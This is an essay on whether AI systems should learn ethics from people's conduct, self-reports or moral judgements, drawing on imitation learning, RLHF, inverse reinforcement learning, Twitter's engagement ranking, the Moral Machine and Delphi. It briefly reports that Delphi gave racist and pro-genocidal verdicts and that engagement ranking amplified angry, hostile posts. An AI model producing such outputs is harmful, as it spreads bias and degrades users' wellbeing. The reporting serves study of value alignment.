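# Human behaviour as a standard for AI ethics when people misreport and misremember what they do

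## Four things a system could learn from people

Value alignment is the work of making AI systems act in accordance with human values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, divides it into a technical part (how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them) and a normative part (which values to build in). A common approach to the normative part is to have the system learn its ethics from human data instead of from rules that a programmer writes. But the several kinds of human data conflict, partly because people misdescribe their own conduct to others and to themselves.

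In an invented example, a shop hands 100 customers too much change, and 30 of them return it. A week later an interviewer asks the same customers what they did, and 60 say they returned it. The interviewer then describes the case to 100 similar people who were never in the shop. Of these, 80 say they would return the money, and 95 say people should.

Suppose a company is building a shopping assistant that pays for things on its user's behalf and sometimes receives too much money back. If the program reproduces the proportions in its training data, it returns the excess in 30, 60, 80 or 95 cases out of 100, depending on which data the company used. If it follows the majority instead, it always keeps the money when trained on what customers did and always returns it when trained on any of the things people said.

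The lowest of these numbers is close to one measured in an experiment. *Do customers return excessive change in a restaurant?* (Azar, Yosef and Bar-Eli, 2013) describes how diners who paid cash received 10 or 40 shekels too much in change (about $3 or $12). Of 192 customers, 64 returned the extra money, or one third. Regulars returned it much more often than one-time customers. *A field experiment on dishonesty* (2021), which repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan, reports that customers also returned the larger sum more often than the smaller. "What people do" therefore varies with the customer and the sum, and a designer who records regulars will get a stricter assistant than one who records one-time customers.

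### Conduct, and what people say about it

Conduct (the 30) is what people do, as an observer or a record would show it. A self-report (the 60) is a person's account of what they did. A self-prediction (the 80) is a person's statement of what they would do. A moral judgement (the 95) is a statement of what is right or wrong to do, whether or not the speaker does it.

Self-reports and self-predictions are claims about conduct, so conduct can prove them false. Only 30 customers returned the money but 60 say they did, so at least 30 of the reports are untrue. The gap between the 80 who predicted they would return it and the 30 who did also points to error, though only at the level of groups, since nobody watched the 80. The 95 who gave a moral judgement made no claim about what anybody does. A customer who keeps the change while thinking it wrong may be weak or a hypocrite, but the till record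 does not refute his judgement.

It is tempting to treat "I would" and "one should" as the same answer in different words. Studies of moral dilemmas suggest otherwise. In *Discrepancies between Judgment and Choice of Action in Moral Dilemmas*, 240 participants went through 24 dilemmas and either judged whether an act was acceptable or said whether they would do it. How close the participant stood to the potential victim mattered more to what people said they would do than to what they called acceptable. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews research that uses a statistical model to separate a person's sensitivity to moral norms from a plain preference for doing nothing. Norms weighed more heavily in judgements, and the preference for doing nothing weighed more heavily in answers about what one would do. (Researchers in this field call the "would you" answers choices or decisions, which can mislead.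 They are self-predictions about an imagined case.)

Economists divide the same material differently, into revealed and stated preferences. A revealed preference is inferred from the choices a person actually makes. A stated preference is expressed in words, in a survey or an instruction, and can reflect almost anything besides conduct. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) describes stated preferences as tending to reflect ideals, intentions or socially desirable responses, and revealed preferences as the product of behaviour under real constraints and trade-offs.

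People's stated preferences can differ from their choices even when they have no reputation to protect. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. One agent received the choices and another received the instructions, and both predicted what the same person would pick in 13 new pairs. The agent with the choices got 74% right, against 71% for the agent with the instructions, and as few as two observed choices were enough to match the written instructions. This small gap seems to arise because people are poor at putting their preferences into words, since it nearly vanished when an AI wrote the instructions instead. About a quarter of the subjects did better with their own instructions than with their choices, and when Ellis and Huang asked people which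 agent they wanted to act for them, they picked the better one about as often as they would have by chance.

### False on purpose, false in good faith

At least 30 customers in the shop example give a false account of the change. Some may remember keeping the money and say otherwise. This is deliberate misreporting, usually motivated by social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Others may believe they gave it back, which is honest misremembering. Survey researchers often group the two together. Democratic Audit's *Asking specific targeted questions can overcome misreporting and bring about greater accuracy* (2014), on people who say they voted but did not, counts both memory failure and social desirability bias as misreporting.

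A survey answer alone doesn't show whether someone is lying or has forgotten, because the liar and the forgetful customer both say "I gave it back". Comparing the answer with a record can show that it is false, but not why. To find out why, an investigator has to change something about the situation, such as how much a person loses by lying. In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, Carlson, Maréchal and colleagues (2020) gave people an incentive to recall their earlier decisions accurately, but participants still tended to remember being more generous than they had been. An error that persists despite such an incentive seems more like misremembering than lying, although someone who cares more about their image than the payment might still lie.

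The 80 pose a separate problem. They have done nothing yet, so they have nothing to hide or misremember. Some sincerely expect to return the money but would not do it, which is mistaken self-prediction. Others are presumably trying to look good to the interviewer here too. Hypothetical bias is the usual name for the overall difference between what people say they would do in an imagined case and what they do when the consequences are real, and it covers both causes.

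How to repair the data depends on why it is wrong. A promise of anonymity may bring out the truth from someone who is lying, but it will not help someone who has the facts wrong. Someone who has misjudged what he would do needs to be tested with real money.

### What the training methods take in

Imitation learning uses a record of people's conduct to train a system to make the same decisions. The record is a set of pairs (*s*, *a*), each holding a situation and the action a person took in it. The engineer adjusts a policy, a rule that maps situations to actions, until its actions differ as little as possible from the recorded ones. In the shop example, a policy that outputs probabilities and fits the record as well as possible will return the money with probability 0.3.

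Behavioural cloning, the simplest form of this method, assumes that the person in the record acts optimally, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) makes explicit. Engineers therefore call that person "the expert". The assumption is reasonable when the record comes from a skilled driver or a surgeon, but in the example of the change, the method would also treat the 70 customers who kept the money as experts.

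Inverse reinforcement learning also starts from conduct, but uses it as evidence of something behind it. The method infers the goals that best explain the observed decisions, given an assumption about how people choose. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, put the contrast as asking "why" an expert acts and not only "how". The result is a reward function, which gives each action in each situation a score, and the system then looks for the behaviour that scores highest. (Textbooks such as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) count this as a branch of imitation learning. For ethics it is better to keep the two apart, since copying an act and inferring its purpose can lead to opposite behaviour.)

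The conclusion depends heavily on what the engineer assumes about how people choose. If customers notice the error and do what they most want, the 70 show that most people value a little money above honesty. But if the engineer allows that many customers never count their change, the same 70 are compatible with a population that cares about honesty.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a system on human ratings. Lambert (2025) describes three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to respond to users' questions. They then collect people's preferences between alternative answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer a person would prefer. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers get high scores from the reward model. The method became widely known through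 ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in training a language model.

Here the system learns from raters' judgements of its answers, not of their own behaviour. A rater who kept the excess change last week can still prefer the answer that tells a user to hand it back, so ratings on this question will probably be closer to the 95 than the 30. Many ratings have no moral content. Lambert describes this stage as largely about style and hard-to-quantify preferences.

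OpenAI's early model InstructGPT was trained on a mix of these sources. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for the first stage of training and ranked the system's outputs for the second. Training on the written answers is imitation learning in form, but the contractors were showing how a good assistant ought to answer, so even this imitation is closer to learning from people's judgement than from their ordinary conduct.

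Researchers differ somewhat on what to call such data. Ouyang and colleagues say that their procedure aligns the model to the "stated preferences" of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, trace RLHF to the economic theory of revealed preference. "Stated" seems the better word. A rating is a choice between two texts, which gives some support to "revealed", but the rater does not have to live with the winning answer, and a choice with no consequences for the chooser is closer to a survey response than to a purchase.

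None of these methods needs self-reports or self-predictions, but AI systems still receive both in other ways. Before any rating starts, a language model learns to predict text from the internet, where people write at length about what they did and what they would do. A user who writes instructions for an agent, as Ellis and Huang's subjects did, is also making a self-prediction.

### An accurate record and a valid standard

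Arguments about human data often confuse whether the record of people's conduct is accurate with whether an accurate record would be a standard that a system ought to live up to.

With a camera over the till, the company can learn, without asking anybody, that 30 customers in 100 returned the money. It still won't know whether its assistant should return money 30% of the time, and more cameras will not help. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) trace the confusion to the word "values", which can mean either what people see as desirable or ethical principles. Observation can establish what people find desirable, but in their view it cannot establish principles by itself, because no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

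Their example is a robotic wheelchair that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. They write that it could have become a "demon wheelchair" if it had trained on a jostling crowd in New York. Either group would have given it an accurate record of how those people walked. The polite pedestrians were better teachers only by a standard the designers already held when they chose whom the wheelchair should watch.

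The same point applies to how researchers score a method. Ellis and Huang measured both of their agents against the choices people later made. That is sensible for lotteries, because a person's own choice is a fair test of what an agent should have picked for him. If the same score were used for the overpaid change, the method that best predicted the 30 would win, so the scoring would assume from the start that conduct is the target.

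A target here is what designers train or design a system to match, as opposed to the evidence they use to work out what it should match. Reports that are wrong about what people did can still be useful as evidence. The 60 is a poor estimate of how many customers returned the money, but if the false reports come from people who want to look good, they are evidence of which answer people think looks good. A researcher should therefore discard those reports when measuring what people did, but might keep them when studying the local norm.

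There are three main answers to the question of what the target should be:

- Learn from conduct, because what people do when something is at stake shows what they care about better than what they say.
- Learn from moral judgements, because people often know what is right and fail to do it.
- Start from principles, or from what people would want after idealised reflection, with full information and sound reasoning, and use human data mainly to apply them.

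*Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) contrasts programming a machine always to be honest with programming it to be only as honest as the average person.

Published research on alignment relies far more on preferences than on principles. Smart and colleagues read 94 papers and found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, while 9% treated principles as the basis. They also found that 79% neither defined nor described values, though this figure is less reliable because their annotators agreed on the question only modestly more often than chance. The sample is also skewed, because every paper in it cites at least one of four well-known works from the line of research that produced RLHF. It is also unclear how many of the 82% rely on conduct and how many on judgement, because the scoring set preferences against principles,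 and a purchase and a rater's verdict on two chatbot answers both count as preferences.

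## The case for learning from what people do

People who want AI systems to learn from conduct usually begin with the point that acting can mean giving something up. When a diner hands back 40 shekels of excess change, something (honesty, or fear of a scene) mattered more to him than the money. If he only tells an interviewer that he would hand it back, he gives up nothing, and may only know which answer sounds good. This is a large part of why economists infer preferences from choices. The practice has spread to software, and *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes it as ubiquitous in online platforms' models of their users.

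Even honest people may be unable to say what they want. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of highway driving. A driver balances speed against following distance, pedestrian safety, the nuisance of changing lanes and perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane. To program a car to do the same, an engineer must give each of these a numerical weight. Abbeel and Ng can drive, but they admit that they could not set the weights with confidence. They suggest that a driver's goal is "personal happiness", but that description is too vague to program into a car. People teach teenagers to drive by demonstrating, not by listing weights.

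People's choices also seem to reveal how they make moral trade-offs. Few people could say how far they would walk to return an overpayment of a given size, but their choices contain a rough answer. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) applies this idea to an agent that learns by collecting rewards for reaching a goal, where the designers forgot to penalise some unethical way of getting there. It proposes combining the agent's policy with a second policy, learned from a large body of ordinary human behaviour, so that the agent is less likely to break rules that people normally keep. The people in the data need not be pursuing the agent's goal. The method does assume, as the paper states, that most human behaviour is ethical.

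The assumption is probably true of most of what people do in a day. Shoppers walk past thousands of things they could steal, and nobody thinks to write an instruction against stealing each one. The assumption is weakest where wrongdoing is easy and unlikely to be discovered, as in the restaurant experiment, where two thirds of the diners kept the change.

### Choices against written instructions

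In Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, predictions based on subjects' earlier choices matched 74% of their later choices, compared with 71% for predictions based on their written instructions. This small difference supports the argument that people struggle to put their preferences into words. It provides little evidence on whether people take less care over what they say when nothing is at stake, because the subjects had money at stake in their instructions as well as their choices. The experimenters paid each subject a bonus from one lottery, drawn at random from four sets of decisions. AI agents had made three of the sets and the subject had made the fourth, so careless instructions could also reduce the bonus.

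An agent with no information about the person got 65% right, so the choices added nine percentage points and the instructions six. A standard economic model of risk aversion, fitted to the same choices, reached 75%, so the AI probably didn't miss much in those choices.

Whether two choices could match the written instructions depended on which two. Some questions were easy, with one lottery plainly better than the other. Nearly everyone answers such questions the same way, so we learn little about a person from their answers. Other questions were hard, or came from a set designed to catch people departing from the standard theory of rational choice. Two choices from either of these two groups were enough to match the instructions, but two easy ones brought the agent only to 68%.

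Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind the agents, wrote the instructions that nearly closed the gap, working from each subject's 13 choices. Its instructions averaged 1,546 characters, against 239 for the subjects' own, and an agent using them got 73% right. So written instructions can convey most of the information in the choices. But this doesn't show that people could produce the same description by introspection, because the AI could see the choices and had the skill to describe them. Not every AI can do this either, since instructions written by GPT-5.4 scored 71%, no better than the subjects' own.

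Results also differed widely between people. Choices worked better for 46% of subjects and instructions for 28%, with the rest tied. The two did not differ significantly among people who never departed from the standard theory, but choices did relatively better as departures became more frequent. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who depart from the theory more often have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. Excluding ties, 56% of subjects chose the better agent to act for them, a share that guessing could explain.

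It is doubtful how much of this carries over from lotteries to ethics, because scoring agents against people's later choices favours an agent that learns from their earlier choices. Suppose a customer writes "always be honest" and then keeps the extra money when a cashier gives him too much change. An agent that follows his instruction and predicts that he will return the money is marked wrong, though he may prefer that agent. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when social desirability bias or a weakness for immediate rewards makes their choices differ from what they say.

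An agent that receives both a person's choices and their instructions has to follow one when they conflict, and which one it follows currently depends on the model. When the choices and the instructions pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang think the two companies' training methods may explain the difference.

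The experiment probably also understates what people can convey in words, since each subject wrote only once, in an empty box. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, 2023) instead had language models interview users, with open questions or difficult borderline cases. The tasks included moral reasoning. The answers were often more informative than the instructions users wrote unaided or the examples they labelled, and users said the interviews raised considerations they had not thought of.

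### Copying people

A designer who accepts that people's conduct is informative still has to decide how to use it. The most direct way is to copy it, but this reproduces wrongdoing as faithfully as kindness. For example, an assistant that copied customers perfectly would keep excess change as often as they do.

Copying people can go wrong even when they behave well. Suppose a company trains an assistant on the records of a scrupulous bookkeeper, and it departs from her practice once in 1,000 steps in the situations she normally meets. One day it enters a refund as income. Her accounts never contained such an error, so the assistant has no example of what to do next and is more likely to go wrong again.

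Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that because errors compound in this way, the extra loss can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each step adds at most one unit of loss, and the copy errs with probability *ε* at each step in situations the expert would reach. The total extra loss is then at most of order *T*²*ε*. With *ε* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, this allows 10 units of extra loss. If errors did not compound, the figure would be *Tε*, or 0.1.

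*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives an informal argument for the squared term. The probability that the first error comes at step *t* is *ε*(1 − *ε*)^(*t* − 1). If the copy never recovers, it wastes that step and all the later ones, which is *T* − *t* + 1 steps. Multiplying the probability by the number of wasted steps and summing over every *t* gives roughly *T*²*ε*/2 when errors are rare. In the numerical example the sum is about 4.9 wasted steps, which is below the bound but still almost 50 times the number without compounding.

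*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) offers a remedy. The engineer lets the copy act, notes the situations it gets into, asks the expert what to do in them and adds the answers to the training data. This worked well in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros. In ethics, though, a designer who wanted the system to learn from conduct would end up relying on what people say about imagined cases. The bookkeeper has never misreported a refund, so if an engineer asks what she would do after misreporting one, she can only predict her own behaviour, or perhaps judge what one ought to do.

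Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that, under certain conditions, a copy trained only on a fixed record falls short of the expert by an amount that grows in proportion to *T*, rather than to its square, for a given number of demonstrations. The engineer has to train with the logarithmic loss, which penalises a policy more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's actual choice. The engineer must also include the expert's own policy among those considered, and use one policy for every step, since the shortfall grows with the square of *T* again if each step has a separately fitted rule. The expert must always do the same thing in the same situation. Foster and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, and the copies did not fall further behind the expert as the tasks got longer. Their results for generating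 text were less clear-cut.

The last condition is a problem for anyone who wants to learn from a population, because a group in which 30 of 100 customers return the money looks to the learner like one expert who acts partly at random. Foster and colleagues found that quadratic growth is unavoidable for such experts in the worst case, although it can disappear if single mistakes are easy to recover from.

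How badly errors compound also depends on the type of action. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes compounding as fairly benign when the system picks from separate options. It can be much worse with continuous actions, such as setting the angle of a steering wheel. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task and that longer demonstrations do not help. Returning or keeping money is a choice between separate options, and so is picking the next word of a reply, so the milder results are more relevant to a shopping assistant than to a household robot.

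Compounding error therefore looks like an engineering problem with partial solutions. These results do not address inherited wrongdoing, because they all measure a copy against its expert, and an exact copy of a thief would score as well as the thief. Foster and colleagues stress that they do not assume the expert acts optimally.

### Conduct as evidence of what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, wants machines to learn from what people do without copying it. His book *Human Compatible* (2019) proposes three principles, which he restates in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible. It starts out uncertain about what those preferences are. The ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

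In the talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell says that people, himself included, behave badly, but that a robot learning from them "doesn't have to copy the behavior". The third principle is therefore not a call for imitation, though it can sound like one. Someone who keeps raiding the fridge may be better off with a robot that helps him resist.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the example of a robot that watches someone in the morning and should learn that the person wants coffee, without coming to want coffee itself. The paper models this as a game in which the human and the robot receive the same payoff, based on what the human values, but only the human knows what that is. The robot assigns probabilities to hypotheses about what the human values and revises them as the human acts. Under suitable assumptions, such a robot has reason to let a person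 switch it off, because the attempt is evidence that it has misjudged what the person wants.

"Behaviour" in this theory includes speech as well as actions such as buying things. In the coffee example, the person may explain the steps, and the robot may ask what a button does. On Russell's view, a self-report can therefore count as evidence, as long as the machine has a sensible model of when people say false things. The theory also allows for people who act differently because a robot is learning from them, for instance to teach it. In experiments, people do behave differently when they know they are training an AI.

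The ethics in Russell's scheme come from the first principle, not from people's conduct. That principle covers everybody's preferences, not only the user's. If a cashier has to make up the shortfall, her preferences count too, so the assistant might return the money even though its user would rather keep it. Russell's list of unsolved problems includes how to weigh one person's preferences against another's and what to do about the preferences of evil people.

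Inferring what people want from what they do is also less reliable than the coffee example suggests, as Abbeel and Ng's method for learning to drive shows. They assume that the driver is trying, not necessarily successfully, to maximise a weighted sum of features such as collisions and time spent in the middle lane. Their program looks for weights under which the driver beats every policy it has found so far, works out the best policy for those weights, and repeats. It stops when it can produce a policy whose average feature totals are within a small distance *ε* of the driver's. That policy's performance is then also within *ε* of the driver's under any set of weights up to a fixed size, so the engineers never need to find the true weights.

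This guarantee makes the method practical, but it also means the program reproduces the driver's actual results. If the driver has more collisions than he would like, a policy that matches his totals has just as many. Teaching slides from the University of Toronto show such a method applied to "nice" and "sloppy" styles of parking. To do better than a sloppy driver, a system would need to know which parts of his driving he regards as mistakes, and there is a proof that it cannot learn this from his conduct alone.

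### When platforms rank by engagement

Social media companies make this kind of inference on a large scale. In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. A company that ranks posts this way treats engagement with a post as a sign that the user wants to see it.

Kleinberg and colleagues compare such a company to a party host deciding whether to refill a bowl of potato chips that a guest has nearly finished. The guest may love chips, or may hope that someone will take the bowl away. The host could safely refill a bowl of salad, but an empty bowl looks the same in every case.

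Kleinberg and colleagues turn this into a model of a user who looks at one item after another. After each item, there is a probability *p* that an impulsive part of the user, which they call system 1, moves straight on to the next. Otherwise a thoughtful part, system 2, decides whether to stay. System 2 still wants more after each item with probability *q*, and once it has had enough, further items have no value to it. Every item also takes time the user could have spent elsewhere.

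By these definitions, system 2 wants 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and impulse adds another *p*/(1 − *p*) unwanted ones. The table uses invented numbers, with each wanted item worth two units and the time spent on any item worth one.

| Items system 2 wants, on average | Probability that impulse takes over (*p*) | Average length of a visit | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 5 items | 5 |
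| 5 | 0.8 | 9 items | 1 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 items | 9 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 14 items | −4 |

A platform that measures only the length of visits cannot tell the second row from the third, although the user in the third gets nine times as much out of the visit. In the last row, the visit has negative value for the user. The user foresees this through System 2 and quits the platform, although the same change had steadily raised engagement up to that point.

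The platform in this model is designed only to serve the user's welfare, but it still goes wrong because it is built on the assumption that people choose what they want. Kleinberg and colleagues avoid this mistake by treating system 2's preferences as the real ones. That is a reasonable choice for chips, but it doesn't follow from the user's behaviour.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's ranking with what users said they wanted. Over two weeks in February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten the engagement ranking would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see more like it, without being told which set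 it came from.

The engagement ranking selected tweets that expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). The tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Readers felt worse about their opponents afterwards. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023) also found that the platform amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets.

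Users rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking slightly higher than the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement was some evidence, though weak, of what they wanted. For political tweets, they rated the algorithm's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's own tests had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform. Some of the gap between engagement and ratings could come from the survey, since a person who enjoys an angry tweet may not like to admit it. But the gap is also what one would expect if anger holds people's attention whether or not they are glad of it.

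A ranking system may also change the people it learns from. Russell argues that an algorithm rewarded for clicks will learn to make users more predictable, since it is easier to find things that predictable users will click on. The Twitter audit could not test this because it compared timelines at a single point in time.

Milli and colleagues also built an alternative timeline for each user from the ten tweets, out of roughly 20 the user had rated, that the user said they most wanted to see. It was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement timeline. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side, and the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as in the engagement timeline.

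This part of the study was exploratory, and the small pool of tweets limits it. The engagement algorithm had picked about half of them, so users may have had few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. In another version, Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring those that did not express hostility to the reader's opponents. This greatly reduced the hostility without filling the timeline with tweets from the reader's own side. However, the preference for civility in that version came from the researchers, not from the users' clicks or answers.

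## The case for learning from what people judge right

In the shop example, 95 people in 100 say that customers should return excess change, but only 30 return it. People who want AI systems to learn from moral judgements see this gap as a reason to ask people what is right. A customer who keeps the money may know that he shouldn't, and a system trained on his judgement can learn this without copying his behaviour. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, want communities to decide what they believe is right and then make sure that machines, "unlike humans, unerringly follow these moral preferences".

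People can also judge situations that hardly anyone has been in. Anyone can say whether a self-driving car should hit one person or another, but an engineer who wanted the car to copy drivers would have almost no record of how they make that choice. Drivers who die in such crashes cannot report that they had a choice, as Awad and colleagues point out, and survivors may not have realised they had one.

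Asking the public may also give a system some legitimacy. A carmaker that writes its own rules has to explain why its engineers' opinions should decide who gets hurt. Awad and colleagues think that neither engineers nor ethicists should settle this alone, partly because a rule that every ethicist accepted would be useless if the public refused to use cars that followed it. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, add that a system trained on many people's answers depends less on the moral views of the researchers who build it. They admit that they still had to make some value-laden choices.

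### The Moral Machine

Awad and colleagues opened the Moral Machine website in June 2016. It showed each user a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and two possible outcomes. Different characters would die depending on whether the car stayed on course or swerved. The user clicked on an outcome to answer "What should the self-driving car do?", so users were asked for a moral judgement, not a prediction of what they would do at the wheel.

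The dilemmas came in sessions of 13. One was entirely random, and the other 12 tested species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each. The software also randomly varied which group would survive if the car did nothing, whether one group was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This gave about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a user almost never saw the same one twice.

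By the time of the 2018 paper, the site had collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. About 2.3 million people took part, according to Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*.

Because the other features varied at random, Awad and colleagues could measure the effect of one characteristic at a time. The probability that users spared the younger characters was 0.49 higher than the probability that they spared the older ones, so the young survived in about three cases out of four. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users also tended to favour women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, though less strongly.

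Some of what people judge right conflicts with official guidance. In 2017 a German ethics commission proposed rules for automated driving that prohibit any distinction between people by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues write that policymakers need not follow public opinion, but that those who give children no special status will have to explain why, and should expect a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

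The answers also differed between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters, which they call Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. Users in countries with more economic inequality favoured high-status characters more. Awad and colleagues suggest, as one explanation, that regular encounters with inequality shape people's moral preferences. If so, judgements depend more on how people live than the argument for using them suggests.

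The 2018 paper measured preferences but did not build a program that could act on them. Several of the same researchers published a voting-based system for ethical decisions that year, which appears in the list of publications in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Sample Project*. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, by Gros, Kester and colleagues, describes a more recent attempt to express the public's moral preferences as a quantitative model for automated vehicles.

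### Cars for other people

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), three of the researchers behind the Moral Machine, ran six online surveys of people in the United States for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*. In the first, 76% of 182 participants thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians.

In another survey, participants imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car. The median rating was 50 out of 100 for a car that protected its passengers regardless of the harm to others, and 19 for one that minimised casualties. In a further survey, people divided 100 points between different ways of programming a car. The program that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a program for other people's cars, and 33 as one to buy.

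The gap in these surveys is between participants' moral judgements and their predictions about what they would buy, not between what they said and what they did. Nobody bought a car, so the surveys don't show whether those predictions would hold in a real purchase. But a manufacturer that followed the moral judgements would still build different cars from one that followed the predictions.

The surveys also weaken the argument from legitimacy, because they suggest that people can judge a rule the most moral without agreeing to live under it. Respondents approved of self-sacrificing cars but did not want the law to require them. Average support for legal enforcement stayed below the midpoint of the scale even when the sacrifice would save ten people. The median likelihood of buying a car was 21 under such a regulation, compared with 59 without it. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that they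 recorded these attitudes when the public issue was very new, and that the attitudes may not last.

### Delphi

Delphi is a language model that takes a short description of a situation and outputs a moral judgement, such as "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". The Allen Institute for AI released it in October 2021.

Delphi's training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contains 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations. *Can Machines Learn Morality? (2021)*, the first paper on Delphi, describes how the developers assembled it from existing datasets of judgements by paid online workers. The largest source, Social Chemistry, accounts for about 1.5 million of the examples. People made fewer separate judgements than these totals suggest, because the developers automatically generated extra examples from existing ones. For instance, they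 turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into the false statement "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and paired it with the answer "no, it is kind".

The developers started with a Google language model of 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) that already had extra training on common-sense questions. They then trained it on the Norm Bank. For each situation *s* and human judgement *j*, training raises *p*(*j* | *s*), the probability that the model assigns to that judgement given the situation. This is behavioural cloning with a judgement in place of an action, so at best the model copies what the people in the data would say.

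In the 2025 journal version, Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi's output matched crowdworkers' judgements on 92.8% of examples it had not seen, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4. Some of this gap probably comes from exposure to the format, because the older GPT-3's score rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples. GPT-3 and GPT-4 are also several generations old, so we can learn little about current systems from the comparison.

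Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* recounts that visitors to the website quickly and easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it. The institute added a disclaimer within days, and later required users to accept terms before asking anything.

Jiang and colleagues later tested Delphi for one kind of bias by combining 38 human rights with 213 social groups, in statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's output denied the right in 1.3% of cases, most often for poor or homeless people and people from regions in conflict. The rate fell to 0.2% when the researchers inserted "should", as in "poor people should have the right to own property". The first wording can be read as a claim about how the world is, so the difference suggests that a model trained on judgements also learns to describe some existing injustice, and that a small change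 in wording can affect whether this appears in its output.

To reduce the bias, the developers paid people to correct the answers to 78,131 questions that visitors had typed into the website, many of them about race or gender. The error rate for the first wording fell to 0.7%. Another version, Delphi-Hybrid, combines the model's output with ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert. It did 3.7% better on morally charged trick questions and 2.0% worse on the Norm Bank. Jiang and colleagues conclude that Delphi is not ready to be an authoritative guide to everyday ethical decisions.

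### Choosing who gets a kidney

When a donated kidney would suit several patients, someone has to decide who receives it. In preference elicitation, researchers ask people to choose between pairs of options and then fit a model to their choices. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) cites work by Freedman and colleagues (2020) that used this method to break ties in kidney exchanges, which match donors with patients.

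Boerstler and colleagues showed participants two fictional patients at a time and asked which should get a kidney. In the first of two studies, the patients differed in how many decades of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much alcohol they drank before diagnosis, and how many serious crimes they had committed.

To turn a person's choices into a rule, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model for paired comparisons. It assumes that each feature has a fixed weight *β* for that person. If *d* is the difference between patient A and patient B on a feature, then

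log [*P*(A) / *P*(B)] = *β*₁*d*₁ + *β*₂*d*₂ + *β*₃*d*₃ + *β*₄*d*₄

where *P*(A) is the probability that the person chooses patient A. The software looks for the weights that best fit the choices.

Suppose someone's weights are 0.8 for each decade of life gained and −0.3 for each daily drink. Patient A would gain one decade more than patient B but had four drinks a day, while B had none. They are otherwise alike. The weighted sum of these differences is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, so the model predicts this person would choose A about 40% of the time. An allocation program that always follows the more likely choice would give the kidney to B.

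### When the same person answers twice

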